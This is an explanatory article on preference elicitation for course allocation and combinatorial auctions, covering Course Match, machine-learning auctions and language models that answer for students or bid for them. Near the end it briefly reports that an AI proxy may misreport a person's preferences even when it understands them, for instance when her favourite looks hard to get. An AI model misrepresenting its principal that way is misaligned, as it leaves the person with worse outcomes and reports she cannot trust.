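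### After Wharton adopted the system

Wharton introduced the mechanism in autumn 2013 under the name Course Match, for about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses. Exact capacity limits required two more steps. After finding approximate prices, the computer raises the prices of overfull courses until none exceeds its maximum. It then gives students, one at a time, up to 10 per cent more budget to improve their schedules with the remaining seats.

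The language stayed the same, with adjustments limited to between −200 and 200 points. Budish and colleagues explain that some students in early tests thought they could use adjustments to get around the limit of 100 points per course. Because of the experiment, Wharton also trained students to think about how strongly they preferred one course to another, and let them see many more than ten of their top-ranked schedules.

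After the change, the share of students who rated the system as effective in surveys rose from 24 to 53 per cent, and the share satisfied with their schedules rose from 45 to 64 per cent. Budish and colleagues suggest that students were unlikely to have been so satisfied if they couldn't report their preferences. But they acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence about the language, and they don't report how many adjustments students made. The surveys also compare two whole systems, so much of the improvement could have come from the more even distribution of popular courses. In the last autumn of the auction, 32 per cent of second-year students got none of the 20 most expensive courses, compared with 13 per cent a year later.

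Wharton still used Course Match for its autumn 2026 courses. The 2020 manual suggests positive adjustments for courses that have complementary topics or meet back to back. It describes a box labelled "Never give me this combination", which students can tick for courses they don't want to take together, instead of choosing an amount. Wharton's *Course Match* page for 2026 also advises students to give such a combination a value below zero.

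Columbia Business School uses a version of Course Match that asks students for fewer numbers. Its *Course Match Overview* says that Cognomos makes the software and that several similar schools use it. Wharton created Cognomos in 2017 to take over the software, and Budish became a director of the company and owns a share in it. Columbia's student guide tells students to sort courses into four groups, from "Favorite" to "Acceptable", and to rank them within each group. The computer turns these rankings into values, with large gaps between groups and small gaps within them. In the guide's example, four courses in different groups might be worth 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10, while four in the same group might be worth 10,000, 9,500, 9,000 and 8,500.

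This avoids asking for amounts, which caused the most trouble in the experiment, but the computer has to assume how large the steps are. For substitutes, students can limit themselves to one, two or three courses from a group, so one rule replaces the ten adjustments for the five finance courses. The guide describes no equivalent for complements. The student in the course table could rank Statistics and Programming highly, but she couldn't report that they are worth more to her together.

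## Asking about a few bundles and predicting the rest

Columbia's software turns every student's ranking into values in the same way, whereas a learning algorithm can adapt to each person's answers. After a participant values a few bundles, the algorithm predicts the values of all the others and uses the predictions to choose the next question or the final allocation. Participants have less to do, but most of the values are predictions and may be wrong.

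### How much a few answers can reveal

An AI model can predict a person's choices about as well from a few past choices as from written instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an AI model that would make similar choices for them. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, correctly predicted 74 per cent of a person's choices from 13 new pairs when given only their 13 earlier choices, and 71 per cent when given only their written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions, unless those were easy choices that most people would make the same way.

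The model predicted 65 per cent of the choices with no information about the person, so all 13 answers added nine percentage points. A lottery also has only a few features that matter, such as its average payment and its risk, while the value of a schedule can depend on any combination of courses, so bundles probably take more answers to predict.

The computer's choice of questions also matters. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) shows that the question most likely to settle the matter at once is not always the best one. In its example, an auctioneer looks for a price at which exactly one of two bidders will buy an item. He knows that their values are 2 and 1, 4 and 3, or 6 and 5, with probabilities of 25, 35 and 40 per cent. A price of 5 is the most likely to work immediately, but if it fails, neither bidder wants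 the item and he can't tell which of the two lower pairs he faces. Trying 5, then 3, then 1 takes 1.85 rounds on average. Starting at 3 takes 1.65, because if that price fails, he learns whether to try 5 or 1 next.

If he starts at 3.50, one bidder buys if the values are 4 and 3, nobody buys if they are lower, and both want to buy if they are higher. His second price therefore always works, and the average falls to 1.65 rounds. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated auctions, and in all five training runs it learned to start this way. The researchers also construct cases where the difference is much larger. With 100 possible pairs of values, always trying the most likely price takes 34 rounds on average, while repeatedly halving the possibilities takes at most seven.

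In larger auctions, the network's main advantage is that it computes a few hundred times faster than an older method that re-estimates the bidders' values after every round. But the older method needed fewer rounds on average in three of the four types of auction the researchers simulated, counting only auctions that every method completed. In these simulations, each bidder wanted a single bundle and the auctioneer knew which one, so he only had to learn about its value.

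### The loop in an auction

When bidders may value any bundle, the auctioneer needs a way to decide which ones to ask about. Gianluca Brero, Benjamin Lubin and Sven Seuken designed the machine learning-powered combinatorial auction for this purpose. As Maruo and Kashima (2024), in *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants*, describe it, the auctioneer takes these steps:

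1. He asks each bidder for the values of some randomly chosen bundles.
2. He fits a separate model to each bidder's answers, which predicts her value for every bundle.
3. He finds the allocation with the highest total predicted value.
4. He asks each bidder for the value of the bundle she would get. If she has already reported it, he finds the best allocation that gives her a bundle she hasn't valued yet.
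5. He adds the answers to his data and repeats steps 2 to 4 until he reaches the maximum number of questions.
6. He chooses the allocation with the highest total value, counting only values that bidders have actually reported.

Because of the last step, nobody receives a bundle based only on a predicted value. A bad prediction can still keep the auctioneer from asking about a valuable bundle. Suppose the student in the course table has reported 40 for Statistics, 50 for Programming and 35 for Econometrics, and the auctioneer uses an additive model. He already knows her classmate's values of 45, 45 and 30. The model's best allocation gives her Programming and Econometrics and her classmate Statistics, for a total of 85 + 45 = 130. He asks about her pair, and she answers 85, as the model predicted.

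The efficient allocation, which gives the student Statistics and Programming, appears to be worth only 90 + 30 = 120, because her reports so far don't reveal the bonus of 20. There are only seven bundles and the auctioneer never repeats a question, so he soon asks about the pair anyway. With 98 licences, he might never ask about two that are unexpectedly valuable together. Asking about random bundles at the start gives him some chance of finding such bonuses.

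The auctioneer also needs to ask about bundles that nobody will get, because Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments depend on them. In the efficient allocation, the classmate should pay 5 for Econometrics, because without him the student would have all three courses, worth 115 to her instead of 110. If she never reports a value for all three, her best reported value without him is still 110, and he pays nothing. So in every round, all but one of each bidder's new questions come from allocations that leave out one of the other bidders. Under several assumptions, honest answers are then an *ex-post Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no bidder can gain by lying if the others are honest, whatever the others' values are.

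According to Soumalias and colleagues, this auction finds more efficient allocations than the combinatorial clock auction, a common format for spectrum licences in which the auctioneer raises the prices of items that too many bidders want. Later versions that used neural networks were even more efficient. In a large spectrum auction, one percentage point of efficiency can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

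Answering questions takes bidders time, though, and some answers may be redundant if bidders have similar businesses. Maruo and Kashima train all the bidders' models together, penalizing differences between the models' weights, so one bidder's answer also affects the predictions for others. In simulated spectrum auctions, joint training led to better allocations than separate training when there were 196 licences and more than 30 bidders, and when there were 98 licences and 50 bidders with similar valuations. When there are few bidders or their needs differ, the others' answers are less informative.

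### How models fill in the missing values

The first versions of this loop used *support vector regression*, which predicts a bundle's value from its similarity to bundles the bidder has already valued. A formula called the *kernel* measures similarity and determines which interactions the model can represent. Suppose two bundles have c items in common. If the kernel is c, the predictions are additive, apart from a constant. If the kernel also includes c², the predictions can include terms for pairs of items, because c² equals c plus twice the number of pairs in common. For example, two bundles that share three courses also share three pairs, and 9 = 3 + 2 × 3.

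This second model can't represent an interaction among three items, whatever answers the bidder gives. If it fits the student's values for single courses and pairs exactly, it predicts 130 for the full schedule instead of 115, the same error as the pairwise description. Adding c³ to the kernel allows terms for three items, and higher powers allow terms for larger sets. But a more flexible model needs more answers to determine its predictions, and it still doesn't reveal interactions among items that the bidder has never valued together.

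*Monotone-value neural networks*, which Weissteiner and others introduced in 2022, make a weaker assumption. They can represent any valuation with free disposal, and no others. They consist of layers of units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs, may subtract a fixed amount, and limits the result to between zero and a cap. None of the weights can be negative, so adding an item to a bundle never lowers the predicted value.

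Five units are enough to represent the student's valuation exactly. In this formula, S, P and E are each 1 if the bundle includes the course and 0 if it doesn't:

v = 50P + 5S + 35 × min(1, S + E) + 20 × min(1, max(0, 2S + P + E − 2)) + 5 × max(0, S + P + E − 2)

The third term is 35 if she has Statistics, Econometrics or both. This cap makes the two courses substitutes even though no weight is negative. The fourth term adds 20 if she has Statistics and at least one other course, and the last adds 5 if she has all three. Statistics and Programming are therefore worth 50 + 5 + 35 + 20 = 110, and all three courses are worth 115.

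The network still has to find weights like these from a handful of answers. If it fits her reports of 110 for Statistics and Programming and 85 for Programming and Econometrics, it can't predict less than 110 for all three courses or more than 85 for Programming alone. Within those limits, its predictions depend on how researchers build and train it. Soumalias and colleagues note that monotone networks predict better than ordinary ones when people have answered only a few questions. The computer can also use standard optimisation methods to search for the best bundle or allocation, which matters because the loop repeats this search after every round.

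### Combining values and prices

Auctions that use machine learning have mostly asked bidders for their values, while auctions in practice usually announce prices and ask bidders what they would buy. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2025) points out this mismatch and proposes an auction that asks both kinds of question.

Asking both questions limits the possible values of other bundles more than asking either one alone. Suppose Statistics, Programming and Econometrics are priced at 45, 45 and 30, and the student would choose Statistics and Programming and says the pair is worth 110 to her. Her gain is 20, so no other purchase would gain her more. Statistics or Programming alone is therefore worth at most 65, Econometrics at most 50, either of the other pairs at most 95, and all three courses at most 140. The price question alone would put no upper limit on any bundle's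 value, because it only gives information about differences between values. The value question alone would imply only that Statistics and Programming are each worth at most 110 and that all three courses are worth at least 110.

A model can learn from both kinds of answer. A stated value tells it what one bundle is worth, and a choice at given prices limits how much every other bundle can be worth relative to the chosen one. But the price question requires the student to think about all eight possible purchases, which may be why practical auctions need so many rounds of bidding and so much staff time. Canada's 2014 auction of 700 MHz licences, for example, took 108 rounds over 22 business days.

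*Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (2025) applies the approach outside spectrum, in a market for participants who both use and produce electricity. The organiser announces prices, participants choose packages of products, and a monotone model learned from all their past choices helps the organiser set the next prices.

### Correcting students' reports with comparisons

Soumalias and colleagues adapted the loop to courses as Machine Learning-powered Course Match. Students first enter course values and pair adjustments, as in Course Match. The computer then trains a monotone network on each student's entries, calculates rough course prices, and asks the student to compare schedules she could afford, though she doesn't have to answer. It then calculates final prices and chooses schedules using the networks' predictions. A student can therefore receive a schedule she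 was never asked about, unlike a bidder in the auction above.

The questions start with the schedules that look best. Suppose the student has entered her true course values and pair adjustments, including 18 for Writing, and can take any three courses. As before, her entries put Statistics, Programming and Econometrics at 130, just above Statistics, Programming and Writing at 128. If she can afford both schedules and the network reproduces her entries, the first question asks which of them she prefers. The schedule with Writing is worth 128 to her and the other only 115, so she chooses the one with Writing, and that one answer corrects an error that the Course Match language can't avoid.

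But her answer doesn't show what was wrong. The network might learn that the three courses are worth less together, or that Econometrics is worth less in every schedule. The second conclusion would be false, and only further comparisons could correct it.

To get the most from each answer, the computer keeps a sorted list of the schedules a student has compared. It picks the affordable schedule with the highest predicted value that isn't on the list and finds its place by repeated halving. If the list has seven schedules, the student compares the new one with the fourth, then with the second or sixth, and then with one more. These three answers rank the new schedule against all seven. Comparing each new schedule only with the student's favourite would be less informative, because if she still prefers the favourite, her answer gives the order of just that pair.

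With this method, 25 questions are always enough to sort ten schedules, and ten are enough to sort five. A student choosing five of 25 courses has 53,130 possible schedules, so the network must predict the ranking of almost all of them. It learns first from the student's original entries, with settings that keep it from matching them too closely. It then learns from her comparisons, which Soumalias and colleagues consider more reliable.

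### Where the gains in the simulation come from

Soumalias and colleagues tested the system on simulated students who made mistakes in entering their values. Each student forgot roughly half of her course values, starting with the courses she liked least, and nearly half of her adjustments. The values she did enter contained random errors. The researchers set the size of these errors so that the simulated reports resembled those of the students in Budish and Kessler's experiment. In the main test, 100 students each wanted five of 25 courses, nine of which were especially popular. There were 25% more seats in total than the students wanted.

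The table shows the value of students' final schedules as a percentage of the average value when the computer knows everyone's true preferences.

| Information the computer has | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 100.0 | 73.1 |
| Course Match entries without mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |
| Course Match entries with mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| The same entries and 1 comparison | 80.1 | 42.6 |
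| The same entries and 10 comparisons | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| The same entries and 20 comparisons | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| The same entries and 10 random comparisons | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| The same entries and 10 comparisons with the favourite so far | 86.7 | 46.3 |

Across the settings tested, ten comparisons raised the average student's value by 7 to 11 per cent and the worst-off student's by 17 to 29 per cent. Random questions were almost useless because most concern schedules the student would never get. Comparing each new schedule only with the favourite helped the average student nearly as much as sorting did, but helped the worst-off student much less.

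In the second row, where students make no mistakes, Course Match's language loses only 1.2 per cent of the average value, even though it can't express interactions among three or more courses. The simulated preferences therefore contain few important interactions that pairs can't describe. Almost all of the gain from comparisons comes from correcting mistaken entries, and the gain is nearly as large when students' true preferences are additive (9.0 per cent for the average student instead of 10.5). The simulation shows that comparisons can repair bad reports, but it barely tests whether they can uncover complicated interactions.

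The size of the gain depends on how many mistakes real students make. The simulator treats all disagreement between reports and choices as errors in the reports, but Budish and Kessler's data suggest that some of it came from mistaken choices. Soumalias and colleagues partly address this. When they halved all the settings that produce mistakes, the system still did significantly better than Course Match. The gains also remained large when students answered many comparisons wrongly.

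A student would usually benefit from answering the questions. If nobody else used the new feature and she answered ten, she would prefer her new schedule in 72 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the number of popular courses, and her old one in 10 to 17 per cent. A university could therefore offer the feature to volunteers without waiting for everyone to take part.

Evidence from real participants supports asking for choices, though in a simpler setting. In *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, Hakimov and Khanna (2025) gave 810 university students formulas for the value of 27 study programmes, each a combination of a university, a field and a tuition level. In the hardest version, field and tuition interacted. Students made many mistakes when they ranked all 27 programmes, even when paid only for accuracy, and more when the formula was more complicated. Ranking universities, fields and tuition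 levels separately didn't help, with or without weights for the three attributes.

Participants were most accurate when they picked one programme from those still available on their turn, even compared with participants who were paid to rank all the programmes accurately. This suggests that asking for one choice at a time works better than simplifying the reporting language. But the participants had a formula for calculating their preferences, while a real student has to work out whether she wants three quantitative courses in the same term.

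### A language model that answers for the student

Few students will answer dozens of comparison questions. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, each student instead writes one description of her preferences, and a language model uses it to answer the questions for her. The student also enters values in Course Match as usual.

In simulations, this raised the value of a student's schedule by 19.3 per cent over the one Course Match would choose from her entries alone. When the simulated students answered 20 questions themselves, the increase was 14.2 per cent. The language model made mistakes, but it was right more than 71 per cent of the time in every version tested, and it can answer far more questions than a student would.

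The students were simulated, and another language model wrote their descriptions from their exact preferences, including complements and substitutes, with instructions to leave out the numbers. A description could mention a preference that the same student had forgotten to enter in Course Match, whereas real students may forget the same things in both places. Seats were also unlimited, so every student could have any five courses, and the result doesn't show how large the gains would be when students compete for popular courses.

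The networks' predictions remained rough. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between the predicted and true rankings of schedules, it rose from 0.27 before the language model's answers to 0.39 afterwards. Among the best tenth of schedules, which matter most, it rose from 0.12 to 0.28.

### What a description can and can't convey

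In free text, a student can cover a whole category of courses with one sentence. A student who wants at most one of five finance courses has to enter ten adjustments in Course Match, but can write this in a few words. The same goes for someone who wants all her classes close together so that she has a free day. The student in the course table could write that Statistics and Programming complement each other, that Statistics and Econometrics overlap, and that all three would be a heavy load. She can't enter the last of these in Course Match because it is an interaction among three courses.

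However, her description contains no amounts. If a language model must choose between Statistics with Programming and all three courses, it may choose the pair because of the heavy load. The student would choose all three, which are worth 115 to her, while the pair is worth 110. Adding amounts to the description would require her to do the task that students in Budish and Kessler's experiment found hardest.

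Asking the language model more questions can't make up for something the student forgot to mention. The training method in the course study rests on a proof that the student's true valuation still fits the answers best if the language model is right more than half the time. The proof is reassuring when errors are scattered, but if the student forgets to say that the three courses together are a heavy load, the model may be wrong about every schedule that contains them, and each further question about those schedules would reinforce the mistake.

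People also leave out a lot. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people's instructions averaged 239 characters. When Claude described each person's preferences from their 13 choices, its descriptions averaged 1,546 characters. A model using those descriptions predicted 73 per cent of the new choices, almost as many as a model that saw the 13 choices themselves. Most of the weakness therefore came from what people wrote, not from the use of text. A system could ask a student to make a few choices, draft a description from them, and let her correct it.

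Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested free text in an allocation problem with real people. They asked 781 workers on Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to describe the tasks they liked, rank 50 tasks, and choose one to apply for. A language model turned each description into numerical values. The researchers then simulated three ways of assigning the tasks:

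- Participants took turns in random order, and each got the best remaining task on their own ranking.
- Participants got the task they had applied for, with a random draw if several people wanted the same one.
- Participants spent equal budgets of artificial money in a market, based on the language model's values.

Two days later, 704 of them came back and chose between the resulting tasks without knowing where each had come from. When few people wanted the same tasks, the language model's option was the least popular. When many did, its share rose substantially, but participants still most often chose the task that came from their own ranking. Rusak and colleagues conclude that participants prefer the language model's matches when competition is strong, but their data support only the weaker claim that these matches do better against the alternatives as competition increases. It's also unclear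 from the experiment how much of the difference was due to the descriptions, because the options differed in both the source of the preferences and the method of assignment.

The participants' own rankings were far from complete. Turning the random starting order into the average participant's final list took only about 19 moves, while fully sorting 50 tasks typically takes about 39. Many people had arranged their favourites and left most of the middle alone. That may explain why their rankings still worked well, since people usually got a task near the top. Each participant received only one task, so the experiment did not test how well descriptions convey complements.

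### Language models as bidders' representatives

In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) give each bidder in an auction a language model that questions her and submits XOR bids for bundles on her behalf. They start from the method of Lahaie and Parkes, in which the auctioneer asks for a new value whenever a bidder prefers another bundle at the current prices. He then asks about smaller and smaller versions of that bundle to find out which items she needs.

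The language model shortens this process by predicting the values of bundles that the bidder hasn't mentioned. The best version, which also begins with an open question about her preferences, reached nearly efficient allocations with up to five times fewer questions than the older method.

The model submits only 75 per cent of each value it guesses, because low guesses are easier to correct than high ones. A bidder's price for a bundle equals the bid her representative has made for it. If the model guesses too low, the bundle looks underpriced to her, so she will object when the auctioneer proposes something worse, and the model can then query its true value. If the model guesses too high, the price can put her off a bundle she might have wanted, or she may pay more than the bundle is worth to her.

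For instance, if the model correctly predicts that Statistics and Programming are worth 110 to the student, it bids 82.50 for them. Suppose the auctioneer instead offers her Programming and Econometrics at their true value of 85, which gives her no gain. She would gain 27.50 from Statistics and Programming at their current price, so she objects, and her objection reveals the mistake.

This study also simulated its bidders, using a language model to play each one from a short written description, and assumed that they answered honestly. A language model may interpret another model's answers more easily than those of a real bidder with half-formed plans. The guessing step requires a prediction for every bundle the bidder hasn't valued. With 20 items there are more than a million of these, so in this form the step suits only small auctions.

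### Honest answers when a model speaks for someone

Students may still be tempted to misreport when a network predicts their values. Soumalias and colleagues argue that students in a large school have little to gain by lying, for the same reason as in Course Match. They assume that the network's predictions improve when a student answers honestly. The argument is weaker for a small programme, where one student can noticeably affect demand for a course.

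Auctions are harder because a bidder's answers affect both the payments and the questions the auctioneer asks next. Answers can also be valuable to others, as in the systems for trading between large investors discussed in *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026). An investor's answers there may reveal what she is about to buy or sell, so honesty can cost her money however carefully the organiser designs the payments.

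A language model may also misreport a person's preferences even when it understands them, perhaps because her favourite option looks hard to get. People do this too. In Hakimov and Khanna's experiment, students misreported more often when their rankings determined which programme they got than when they earned money for accuracy, although honesty was the best strategy in both cases. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studies this problem by having language models act as students applying to schools. In one version the model gives a full ranking, and in another it answers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular school is the student's favourite among those left.

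The choice of language model can matter too. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, when a person's past choices and written instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Two students with identical preferences and descriptions could therefore get different courses if different models represented them.

Participants may not notice when their representative does badly. Ellis and Huang let people choose whether the AI would use their past choices or their instructions. Among those for whom one worked better, only 56 per cent picked it, which is not significantly more than chance. Involving people in the design may not solve this. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people to build models of their preferences about household energy, and warns that taking part may lead people to trust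 the result too much.
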